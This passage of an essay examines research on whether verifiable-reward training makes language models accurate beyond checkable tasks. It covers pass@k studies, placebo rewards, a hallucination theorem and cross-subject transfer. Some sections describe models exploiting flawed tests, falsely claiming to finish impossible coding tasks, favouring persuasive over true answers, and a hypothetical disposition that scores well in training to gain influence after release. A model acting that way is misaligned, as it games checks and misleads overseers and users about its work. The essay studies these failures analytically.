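If training one trait also strengthens related ones, it can spread faults as well as virtues. A verifier rewards cheating when it accepts a program that exploits a weakness in the tests, and it rewards bluffing when it gives no credit for "I don't know". Marks and colleagues warn that training a model to deny knowing something it does know, such as its own instructions, could make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. On this account, mistakes in the checks for algebra or programming could make a model less honest on subjects where no check was applied, such as glaciers.

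Traits don't always spread this far. Researchers at Anthropic have described a model that exploited flawed coding tests but in ordinary chat behaved as its developers intended. People's traits can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. The chemist Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which controlled trials did not support.

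The Assistant's character also can't supply knowledge that the network lacks. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to someone in the author's story. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C cannot write a character who reliably knows better, however honest that character is. A careful Assistant might be less likely to bluff about the glacier and more likely to state its uncertainty, but its forecast would still be only as good as the network's knowledge of snowfall, melting and future emissions.

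Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is, and they expect the case for it to weaken in some respects as developers do more training after text prediction. They also raise the possibility that training might produce a mechanism that switches between characters. If rewards depended on keeping users engaged, for instance, the network might learn to choose whichever character suited the user. A similar mechanism could select a careful mathematician for questions with a single final answer and a persuasive columnist for the rest. Each reply would then come from a recognisably human character, but the model's accuracy would still be check-limited.

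### Several dispositions that earn the same reward

Some AI safety researchers use what they call a behavioural selection model to predict how a trained network will behave. They treat the network as a collection of patterns of computation that compete to influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns reward, whatever the reason for that behaviour. Very different patterns can therefore do equally well. Applied to accuracy, the model suggests at least three dispositions that would get full marks on questions with an answer key:

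| Disposition | With an answer key | When a judge scores the answer without a key | When nobody scores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the correct answer | Correct | Correct, even if it is unwelcome | Correct, as far as the model is able |
| Give the answer that will score best | Correct | Whatever convinces the judge | Uncertain, perhaps the same as for a judge |
| Follow a separate habit for each kind of question | Correct | Whatever this judge has rewarded | Depends on which habit the question sets off |

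A model with the second disposition would satisfy the rule about acceptable answers. It might also value high scores only as a means to another goal. For example, a model whose goal was to have influence after its release would have a reason to score well during training, whatever the influence was for.

Rewards don't separate these dispositions, so the outcome depends on priors, meaning everything else that makes one disposition more likely than another. Some people argue that a single aim is simpler for a network to represent than dozens of habits. Speed may favour habits or a direct attempt at the right answer, because working out how a marker will react takes extra computation. High scores would also serve countless goals, only one of which is being accurate, so a goal picked at random would probably be a different one. Critics reply that training does not pick goals at random, and that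 counting goals means little without evidence about which ones networks tend to learn.

What a model learned from text may matter more than any of these considerations. Training with rewards can strengthen only replies that the model produces. If a model writes eight replies to a programming task and none exploits a flaw in the tests, that training step cannot reward the exploit. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned a high reward. Their behaviour therefore stays closer to what they learned from text than one would predict by working out how to get the highest possible reward.

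Developers can tell some of these dispositions apart by using a question with a known answer. They could truthfully tell a model that the answer key contains an error and that only the erroneous answer will earn credit. A model disposed to give the correct answer would give it anyway, or at least point out the mistake, while one disposed to score well would give the wrong answer without comment. The result could be hard to interpret, because a merely obedient model might also give the key's answer. A model that expected to be withdrawn for failing such a test might also behave well to pass it.

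In a later clarification, the proponents of this approach stressed that it matters to tell such dispositions apart because they produce nearly identical behaviour in training but can lead to very different behaviour after release. They also acknowledged that their account leaves out influences that may be the most important. A system that reasons about its own aims may revise them, and copies of a model that share a memory may pass habits to one another. A model's answers about glaciers could then change after its release without any change to its parameters, and the rewards it received in training would be a poor guide to the new answers.

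### Rewards from judges who cannot check

Unlike RLVR, preference training covers questions like the one about the glacier. Its rewards can therefore favour one answer over another, though not necessarily the true one.

Suppose that an answer key or a test covers 70% of the training questions, and that both an accurate model and a check-limited one get all of these right. On the other 30%, a judge either approves an answer or doesn't. The accurate model gives true answers, which win approval 80% of the time, and the check-limited model gives persuasive ones, which win approval 90% of the time. A true answer might lose approval because it admits that estimates for the glacier differ by thirty years, whereas a persuasive one names a date. The average rewards are:

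accurate: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94

check-limited: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97

Training now favours check-limited accuracy. If u is the share of unchecked questions, t the approval rate for true answers and p the rate for persuasive ones, the advantage of the check-limited model is

u × (p − t)

The checked questions do not appear in this formula. Adding more of them shrinks the advantage but can't reverse it. With 99% of the questions checked, the advantage falls from 0.03 to 0.001 and still favours persuasion. Only better judgement can reverse it. If judges approved 90% of true answers and 80% of persuasive ones, the accurate model would earn 0.97 and the persuasive model 0.94, and preference rewards would be a good reason to expect accuracy on unchecked questions.

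A small advantage may have little effect in practice. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes a large group of answers to one unchecked question, half of them true and half merely persuasive. If the average approval is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, true answers might have an average advantage of −0.14 and persuasive ones +0.14. On a checked question with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, about seven times as large. If what the model learns from checked questions also improves its other answers, that improvement could outweigh the effect of rewarding persuasion. The penalty for drifting from the original model also limits that effect.

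*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect training to pull unchecked answers in the wrong direction. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, addresses plans to have AI systems do the research meant to make later systems safe. Its argument covers any task that lacks clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. When people reward work of this kind, training removes the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

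For example, suppose a model's reports contain 60 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 40 subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 6 obvious and 36 subtle errors remain. The total has fallen from 100 to 42, so the reports are more accurate. But reviewers would catch only about 21% of the remaining errors, compared with 58% of the original ones. Someone who judged the reports by the errors reviewers found would see a fall from 58 to 9 and think training had worked much better than it had.

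In this illustration training only removes errors, so concentration alone does not make a model less accurate. The greater danger is that training might also produce new errors by rewarding persuasive answers that the model would not otherwise have given. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this pressure could make errors harder to spot over time, but they do not measure its strength. They cite convincing but false mathematical proofs as an early example. They also report that in developers' own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. The developers could detect this behaviour because they knew that the tasks were impossible. The results show that models sometimes present failure as success, but they do not measure how often this happens when nobody can tell.

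Bowkis and colleagues add that a model's errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look, and that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

The best reply to this argument is that judges can improve. A judge who cannot assess a whole forecast may be able to assess parts of it. In one proposal, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers until they reach a single point of disagreement that a person can settle. If true claims are easier to defend in a debate than false ones, approval will favour the truth more often, and p may fall below t. Bowkis and colleagues agree that dividing a question this way helps when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they doubt that this will always be the case. Some parts will still need judgements on which experts disagree, and existing methods don't show how to combine uncertain conclusions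 that depend on the same assumptions.

Another reply is that good performance on tasks people can supervise will carry over to tasks they can't. Models already write well, for example, although no program can mark an essay. Bowkis and colleagues answer that readers are fairly good judges of writing, so models may write well because people gave them reliable feedback. Nobody can give equally reliable feedback on a forecast for 2060.

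They suggest testing improvements on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Researchers could ask non-experts to judge a model's answers about glaciers as they are today, with and without a debate to help them, and ask glaciologists which answers were true. This would replace the invented approval rates of 80% and 90% with measured ones. The rates might still differ for a forecast that even the glaciologists can't check.

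## Which part of training the accuracy comes from

Lemon juice prevents scurvy, and many nineteenth-century doctors thought it did so because it was acidic. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875. The doctors had good evidence that lemon juice worked, but they were wrong about which ingredient made it work.

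Attributing a model's accuracy to RLVR could be the same mistake. Mathematics scores usually rise after RLVR, but that doesn't show that rewarding correct answers raised them. The model may already have been able to solve the problems, and almost any further training might have brought out that ability. In that case the accuracy comes mainly from text prediction, and we can infer little from the rewards about how the model will answer the glacier question.

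### Giving the base model more attempts

A single attempt per problem doesn't show whether RLVR gave a model a new ability or made an old one more reliable, so researchers let the model try many times, before and after training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for a problem, they sample n replies, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

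where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen replies are wrong. In the earlier example, two of eight replies to a competition problem were correct, so pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

A model can be ahead at one value of k and behind at another. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and RLVR raises this to 60% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the problems on average, compared with 10% for the base model. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 81% on average, while the trained model can't exceed 70% however many attempts it gets.

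*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RLVR models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model with seven billion parameters solved 23 at least once. After RLVR, the same model solved 19, all among those 23.

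One of their training runs shows how the scores changed over time. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
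| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After RLVR, accuracy on the first attempt nearly tripled on Omni-MATH, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by five points. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR narrows what a model can solve, but their figures support the weaker claim that it adds little. All six versions of the training procedure they compared solved slightly more MATH-500 problems than the base model, even at 256 attempts.

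They also checked whether pass@k can detect a new ability at all. A model trained on long worked solutions from a stronger model beat its base model at every value of k, whereas models trained with RLVR did not. In another test, the base model gave high probability to the RLVR model's replies, which suggests it could easily have written them itself, but this test covered only two problems.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

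AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@1024 may therefore be weak evidence of reasoning. To address this, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt only if both the answer and the working are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written working. If only one of the two correct replies in the example had sound working, the score at four attempts would fall from 79% to 50%.

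Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers could improve reasoning that nobody marks. Let α be the chance that sound working leads to a correct answer, β the chance that unsound working does, p the share of replies with sound working, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of replies, the average advantages under GRPO are:

sound working: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound working: −p(α − β) / σ

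With invented values of p = 0.25, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, sound working has an average advantage of +0.90 and unsound working −0.30. Training then makes sound working more common, provided α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues accept that this can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers. The argument also covers only the training questions.

In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR kept a clear lead over its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, and small on easier benchmarks. RLVR didn't improve accuracy on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, probably because the training set consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

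Wen and colleagues used another language model, with eight billion parameters, to judge the working. They ran it several times on each reply and checked some of its verdicts by hand. But developers had trained this model to imitate a reasoning model, so its verdicts may have favoured working in that style. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and reached a different result. They examined six of the hardest AIME problems that their base model solved and found at least one sound solution for five of them. Six problems are too few to settle the matter, and the two groups mostly examined models of different sizes.

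Programming is a better test, since a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up on programming too, which bad reasoning can't easily explain. Wen and colleagues cite a different RLVR model that stayed ahead of its base model on recent programming problems. So the reply explains some of the mathematics results, but the programming evidence is mixed.

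Pass@k is also a limited measure for uncheckable questions, because having the right answer somewhere among 256 replies is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A model that answers yes or no at random has a pass@10 of 99.9%, but a town that asks it whether the local glacier will survive can't tell which of the ten answers is right. The town needs the first answer to be right, and RLVR clearly improves first answers to problems like those it rewards.

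### Rewards that carry no information

Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo to find out whether the active ingredient matters. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of RLVR, in which the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with the usual procedure but changed the rule for giving rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

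| A reply earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| It gave the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It gave the answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| It gave a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random draw came out in its favour | 21.4 |
| It put some answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which replies are correct, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The gain from rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain, because many of those answers were close to the truth and the working behind them was mostly right. The model also had to finish with a clear answer to earn the reward.

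Random rewards can change a model even though each reply's average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the change to the limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08 before the limit blocked further increases, and a probability can't exceed 1. The limit does block further decreases once the token falls below 0.72. A token that starts at 0.10 is limited in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. Over many random updates, the model therefore drifts towards what it was already likely to write. When the researchers removed the limit, whether a run improved depended on chance, and some runs got worse.

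Before training with random rewards, this model already wrote Python code in 65% of its replies, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of replies with code to as much as 95.6%. To test whether the code was responsible, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every reply with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

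Placebo rewards also mostly failed on other model families. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from them or got worse. OLMo2 did improve substantially when the rewards were correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and also found that placebo rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama.

The family is only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an early version of OLMo-2 on prompts that each contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Rewards again depended on chance. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although it saw none during this training. The result was very different without the instruction. The instruction apparently led the model to use helpful mathematical habits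 it had learned earlier, and training made some of them more common.

Researchers disagree about why placebo rewards produce gains, and Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations. One is that the gains come from the limit on token probabilities. Another is that the limit has too little effect to matter and strong models improve for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes the limit, under random rewards, as mainly changing how varied a model's replies are.

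The remaining explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newer problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025 fit this, since correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

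Some of the gain may also come from a low starting point. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's base models do much worse on questions in the official chat format, so their initial accuracy was probably higher than the studies measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint about papers on reinforcement learning. They say a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt.

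Rewarding correct answers may still be useful. When Shao and colleagues did so, the share of replies with code rose at first and then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language, which they take as a sign that it was learning something real. But on this model and this benchmark, most of the 29.1-point rise in accuracy did not depend on those rewards. A reader who knew only the size of the rise and that developers had rewarded correct answers would naturally have credited the rewards with all of it.

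### Changes inside the network

If RLVR taught a model to reason better, we might expect the network to represent reasoning differently afterwards. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for such a change in 13 saved versions of a small, one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that was learning school arithmetic. They took the model's correct solutions and inserted a mistake in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number. Then they fitted probes to detect the mistake from the network's activations.

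The probes did equally well throughout training. For the added 3, their AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 versions, a variation within the margin of error. The same method did find a change at the final answer, where a probe could tell early versions from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it could barely tell them apart at the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed what the model tended to answer but not how it represented mistakes.

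First-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, though, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest version had already been trained for 200 steps, so any change before that would not show up. In Wen and colleagues' training run, sound reasoning on new problems became more common within the first 20 steps. Bangera and Gupta also found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they say proves that the knowledge was there from the start. The difference was three problems out of 128, and if it is meaningful, it would instead be evidence of new abilities by Yue and colleagues' measure.

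All these researchers agree that RLVR makes correct first answers more common on problems like those in its training set. They disagree about whether it also produces solutions that the base model would almost never have found. I think the evidence favours the view that, in the short training runs and fairly small models tested, RLVR mostly makes existing abilities easier to draw on. Longer runs may do more. Wen and colleagues cite one that produced new patterns of reasoning, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities. These studies did not examine how training changed commercial models, which are much larger and trained for much longer.

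On the modest view, the knowledge in a model's answers comes mainly from text prediction, and RLVR affects which answer the model gives first. The accuracy of its answer about the glacier would then depend on what it learned from text and on any useful habits that RLVR made more common on all kinds of questions.

### Failures that follow from predicting text

Researchers have already used facts about text prediction to predict where models would fail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the task a network is trained to do, which is to give probable text a high probability. They predicted that a model would be less accurate when the task, the input or the correct output was improbable, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

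Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Only one output is correct, however odd it may be. Bayes's theorem shows how probability could matter anyway:

P(output | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | output) × P(output)

A perfect decoder gives the first factor on the right a value of zero for every wrong sentence, so the second factor has no effect. Suppose instead that a network applies the cipher imperfectly, giving the first factor a value of 0.8 for the correct sentence and 0.02 for a sentence that differs by one word. If people write both sentences equally often, the network makes the correct one 40 times as probable as the wrong one. If people write the wrong one a hundred times as often, the network makes it 2.5 times as probable as the correct one.

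GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the right output was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The researchers found similar effects across eleven tasks.

In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model that had gone through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate on probable examples, and it wrote less reasoning when solving them. Later training had reduced the effect of text prediction but had not removed it. Both models are now old, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in current ones.

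Other predicted failures disappear altogether. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Models read tokens rather than letters, and they may receive this word as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. R1, the same company's reasoning model, spells the word out and reliably counts one D.

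Sometimes we can be certain of the failure without running the model. Kalai and colleagues consider an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and then complete the same sentence with "He" in place of "She". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model has the same chance of writing "her" each time. If that chance is q, the model is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second, which averages one half.

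### Facts that the training text states only once

Kalai and colleagues also prove a result on the false statements that a base model makes about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from anything else. The result depends on the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

This share is out of all examples, not distinct facts. Suppose the text contains ten statements about birthdays: six about Albert Einstein's, two about Marie Curie's, and one each about two other people's. Two of the ten statements are single mentions, so the share is 20%, even though half of the four birthdays appear only once.

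Let s be this share, m the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference, in either direction, between how often the model produces replies to which it gives a probability above 1/m and how often those replies occur in the training data. Training on text prediction tends to make δ small. If the model gave these replies too much probability overall, training would push it to scale their probabilities down, because that would improve its predictions.

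For birthdays, m is 364. With 20% single mentions, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is

0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.180

So the model gives false birthdays at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.90, and the formula gives no useful lower bound.

The proof starts from an estimate by Alan Turing. If we draw N + 1 statements at random, the last one is about a new person exactly when that person appears only once among them. Since the order is random, the last statement is as likely as any other to be a single mention. So the chance that the next question is about an unseen birthday is close to the share of single mentions, which is 20% here.

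The training text contains no information about a birthday it doesn't mention. Someone might as well pick the date at random after training ends, so no learning method can distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

A model that doesn't know a birthday might not answer, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't imply false statements. To connect the two, Kalai and colleagues use the model's probabilities to classify dates as true or false, counting a date as true if its probability is above 1/364. In their setup, half the dates are true and the other half are random wrong dates. The classification is wrong half the time on average for unseen birthdays, so it is wrong at least about 10% of the time over all birthdays.

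Both kinds of mistake by the judge correspond to false statements in the model's writing. If the judge accepts wrong dates, the model gives those dates enough probability to write them quite often. If the judge rejects true dates, a calibrated model has to give a matching amount of probability to replies that it rates as unlikely, and almost all of those are wrong. Together, the two cases mean that the rate of false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate, which again gives a minimum of 20%, minus the small corrections in the formula.

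The theorem makes strict assumptions: every statement in the training text is true, there is only one way to state each fact, the correct answers are random and independent of one another, and the questions people ask have the same distribution as those in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which contains mistakes, to produce more errors than this minimum. A model can also avoid errors by giving up calibration. For example, one that always says "I don't know" never states a false birthday, but its δ is large. Reinforcement learning can change calibration too, as it did for GPT-4, so the minimum applies to base models but not directly to the models people consult.

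### Predicting errors without the answers

McCoy and colleagues' predictions and the theorem about birthdays let us tell whether the cause is present in a new case without first checking the answer, which is difficult with RLVR. We can count how often a training text mentions someone's birthday without knowing the right date. We can also see that a task is unusual before anyone performs it. The probability of the correct output is harder to measure when we don't know the output, but we often know what sort of output to expect. For example, a cipher that hides a list of random words has an improbable solution, whatever the words are.

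By contrast, "developers rewarded correct answers" is true whether the model is answering a question about algebra or one about the glacier, so it gives us nothing to measure that would predict which questions the model will get right.

Frequency and probability are much more useful for predicting errors than for showing that an answer is true. The theorem has the same imbalance. Its minimum error rate holds for every learning method. Kalai and colleagues also prove a maximum, about 20.1% in the example, but only for an ideal method that remembers every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest. A real network may forget or confuse birthdays, so it isn't guaranteed to do as well.

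Real text can also repeat a falsehood many times. Plenty of people have written that we use only 10% of our brains, and learning that claim helps a network predict their writing. The claim's high frequency then helps predict what the model will write, but not whether it is true. GPT-4 did best on the cipher when the message was a probable sentence, and it still got nearly half of those messages wrong.

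The theorem sets no minimum for the glacier question, because a glacier's future is not an arbitrary fact. It depends on snowfall and temperature, and a model could in principle work it out. McCoy and colleagues' results do suggest some caution if few people have written down the true answer. A model would more easily produce a forecast that agrees with most published estimates than a surprising one, whichever is right.

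We can also measure how often a model repeats its own answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a model with three billion parameters answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times. The answers it gave very often were mostly correct and the rare ones were mostly wrong, but for answers in between, frequency was a poor guide to correctness.

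Anyone can ask a model the glacier question 64 times and tally the answers. If they are scattered over eighty years, most of them must be wrong, since the glacier can disappear only once. If 60 of them give the same decade, the model may have worked it out each time from information about snowfall and melting, or it may be repeating a popular estimate that turns out to be wrong.

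## Whether accuracy transfers to subjects left out of training

Nobody can mark a model's answer about the glacier, but researchers can leave a subject they are able to mark out of RLVR and then test the model on it. This is a stand-in test, with the omitted questions standing in for uncheckable ones. For example, developers could reward a model only for correct answers in mathematics and then give it a medical examination. Like the question about the glacier, the medical questions earned no rewards during that training, but they have an answer key.

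Psychologists have tested people in this way since at least 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had volunteers practise judging the areas of rectangles and then tested them on larger rectangles and other shapes. The volunteers improved much less on the new figures than on the rectangles they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common.

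A stand-in test needs scores from both before and after the training. DeepCoder-14B, whose developers used RLVR on programming alone, correctly answers 79% of the questions on the medical benchmark MedQA. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the model it was trained from already answered 78% correctly, so rewards for programming did almost nothing to improve its accuracy on medicine.

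If RLVR on mathematics also improved a model's answers about medicine, a subject that earned no rewards, that would weaken the main reason for suspecting that the model's accuracy is limited to questions whose answers can be checked.

### Eighteen models and sixteen benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested 18 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had disclosed their training data. Fourteen had been trained with rewards for mathematics, programming or both, and the other four with rewards for finance, chat or following instructions. The researchers tested each model and the model it started from on the same 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five that mostly require knowledge of medicine, law or finance.

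On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. But six of the 18 models improved outside their training subjects, and eight got worse within them. The median changes were smaller than the averages, with a gain of about 1.7 points in the training subjects and a loss of about 2.5 points in the others.

Some of the largest changes in score probably have little to do with what a model knows. In TabFact, a model judges whether a statement about a table is true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. One model with eight billion parameters fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on it after training on mathematics and programming. If the model had only forgotten how to read tables, it would still have been right about half the time, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a form the marking program could recognise. Scores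 can also rise because a model starts giving answers in a recognisable form. The model with the largest gain outside its training subject, 24.3 points, scored 4.3% on TabFact before training and 64.7% afterwards.

If training on programming teaches a model to state its answers clearly, that is no reason to think its answers about another subject, such as glaciers, have become more accurate. The clarity still helps someone who wants a usable answer, because to them a reply that can't be marked is as bad as a wrong one.

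### Three small models with one subject each

Published models differ in their data and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training subject. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, another on programming, and the third on questions from other subjects that required both knowledge and reasoning. A manual check of a sample of the rewards found that 94% to 99% were correct.

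These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Training subject | MATH-500 | MBPP (programming) | MedQA | LegalBench | FinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.2 | 47.4 | 26.1 | 58.6 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 87.1 | 51.4 | 23.3 | 58.5 | 44.7 |
| Programming | 84.7 | 54.0 | 22.2 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| Knowledge | 85.2 | 49.3 | 22.1 | 58.4 | 41.4 |

No copy made a statistically significant gain over all the subjects it had not trained on. Training on mathematics helped with programming more consistently than training on programming helped with mathematics. The programming copy's score even fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks. Neither the mathematics copy nor the programming copy improved on the knowledge benchmarks taken together.

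Hu and colleagues call mathematics and programming structured subjects, because their solutions follow definite logical steps. They call law, medicine and finance unstructured, because these need background knowledge and judgement. In their results, training on one structured subject helped with another but not with unstructured subjects, whereas training on unstructured subjects did help with mathematics. They suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning.

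A forecast about a glacier would count as unstructured, and training on mathematics did not help with unstructured subjects, so it may not help with the forecast either. But the only large loss was on FinBench, where the copy trained on mathematics dropped 7.3 points. Its scores on the other four knowledge benchmarks moved by less than three points in either direction. MedQA was also a poor test of this model, which scored not far above guessing to begin with.

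There is even less evidence that training on unstructured subjects helps with structured ones. The copy trained on knowledge gained between 0.5 and 4.4 points on the four mathematics benchmarks but got worse at knowledge, even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. One of the 18 published models, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on finance, fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024.

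Longer training on mathematics widened the gap between mathematics and other subjects. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 in other subjects. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. But when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with three billion parameters, that model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other subjects, both statistically significant.

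### Gains in a larger model

A model with 14 billion parameters gave much better results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics alone, and it improved on all eight of their benchmarks in other subjects. They also trained copies to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to similar mathematics problems. The last column gives the results for the copy that imitated long solutions.

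| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After RLVR on mathematics | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA | Health-care examinations | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
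| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval | Recognising invented claims | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

The gain of 15 points in graduate-level science is the most encouraging of these results. The questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and the model earned no rewards for any of them. Its score before the gain was already well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it did not improve merely by learning how to state an answer.

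The gain of almost 55 points on ACPBench is harder to interpret. Its questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, so a score of 10.7% is worse than guessing, and much of the rise probably came from answering in the expected form. This benchmark also dominates the summary figure that Huan and colleagues use, the transferability index:

transferability index = average relative gain in other subjects / average relative gain in mathematics

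A relative gain is the rise divided by the starting score, so it is largest where a model started lowest. On ACPBench it is 54.7/10.7, or 511%, compared with 35% on the science questions. For reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the published index is about 80%. Without ACPBench it would be about 15%. (The published average score for these tasks after RLVR, 60.0%, also appears to be a slip, since the four scores average 51.0%.)

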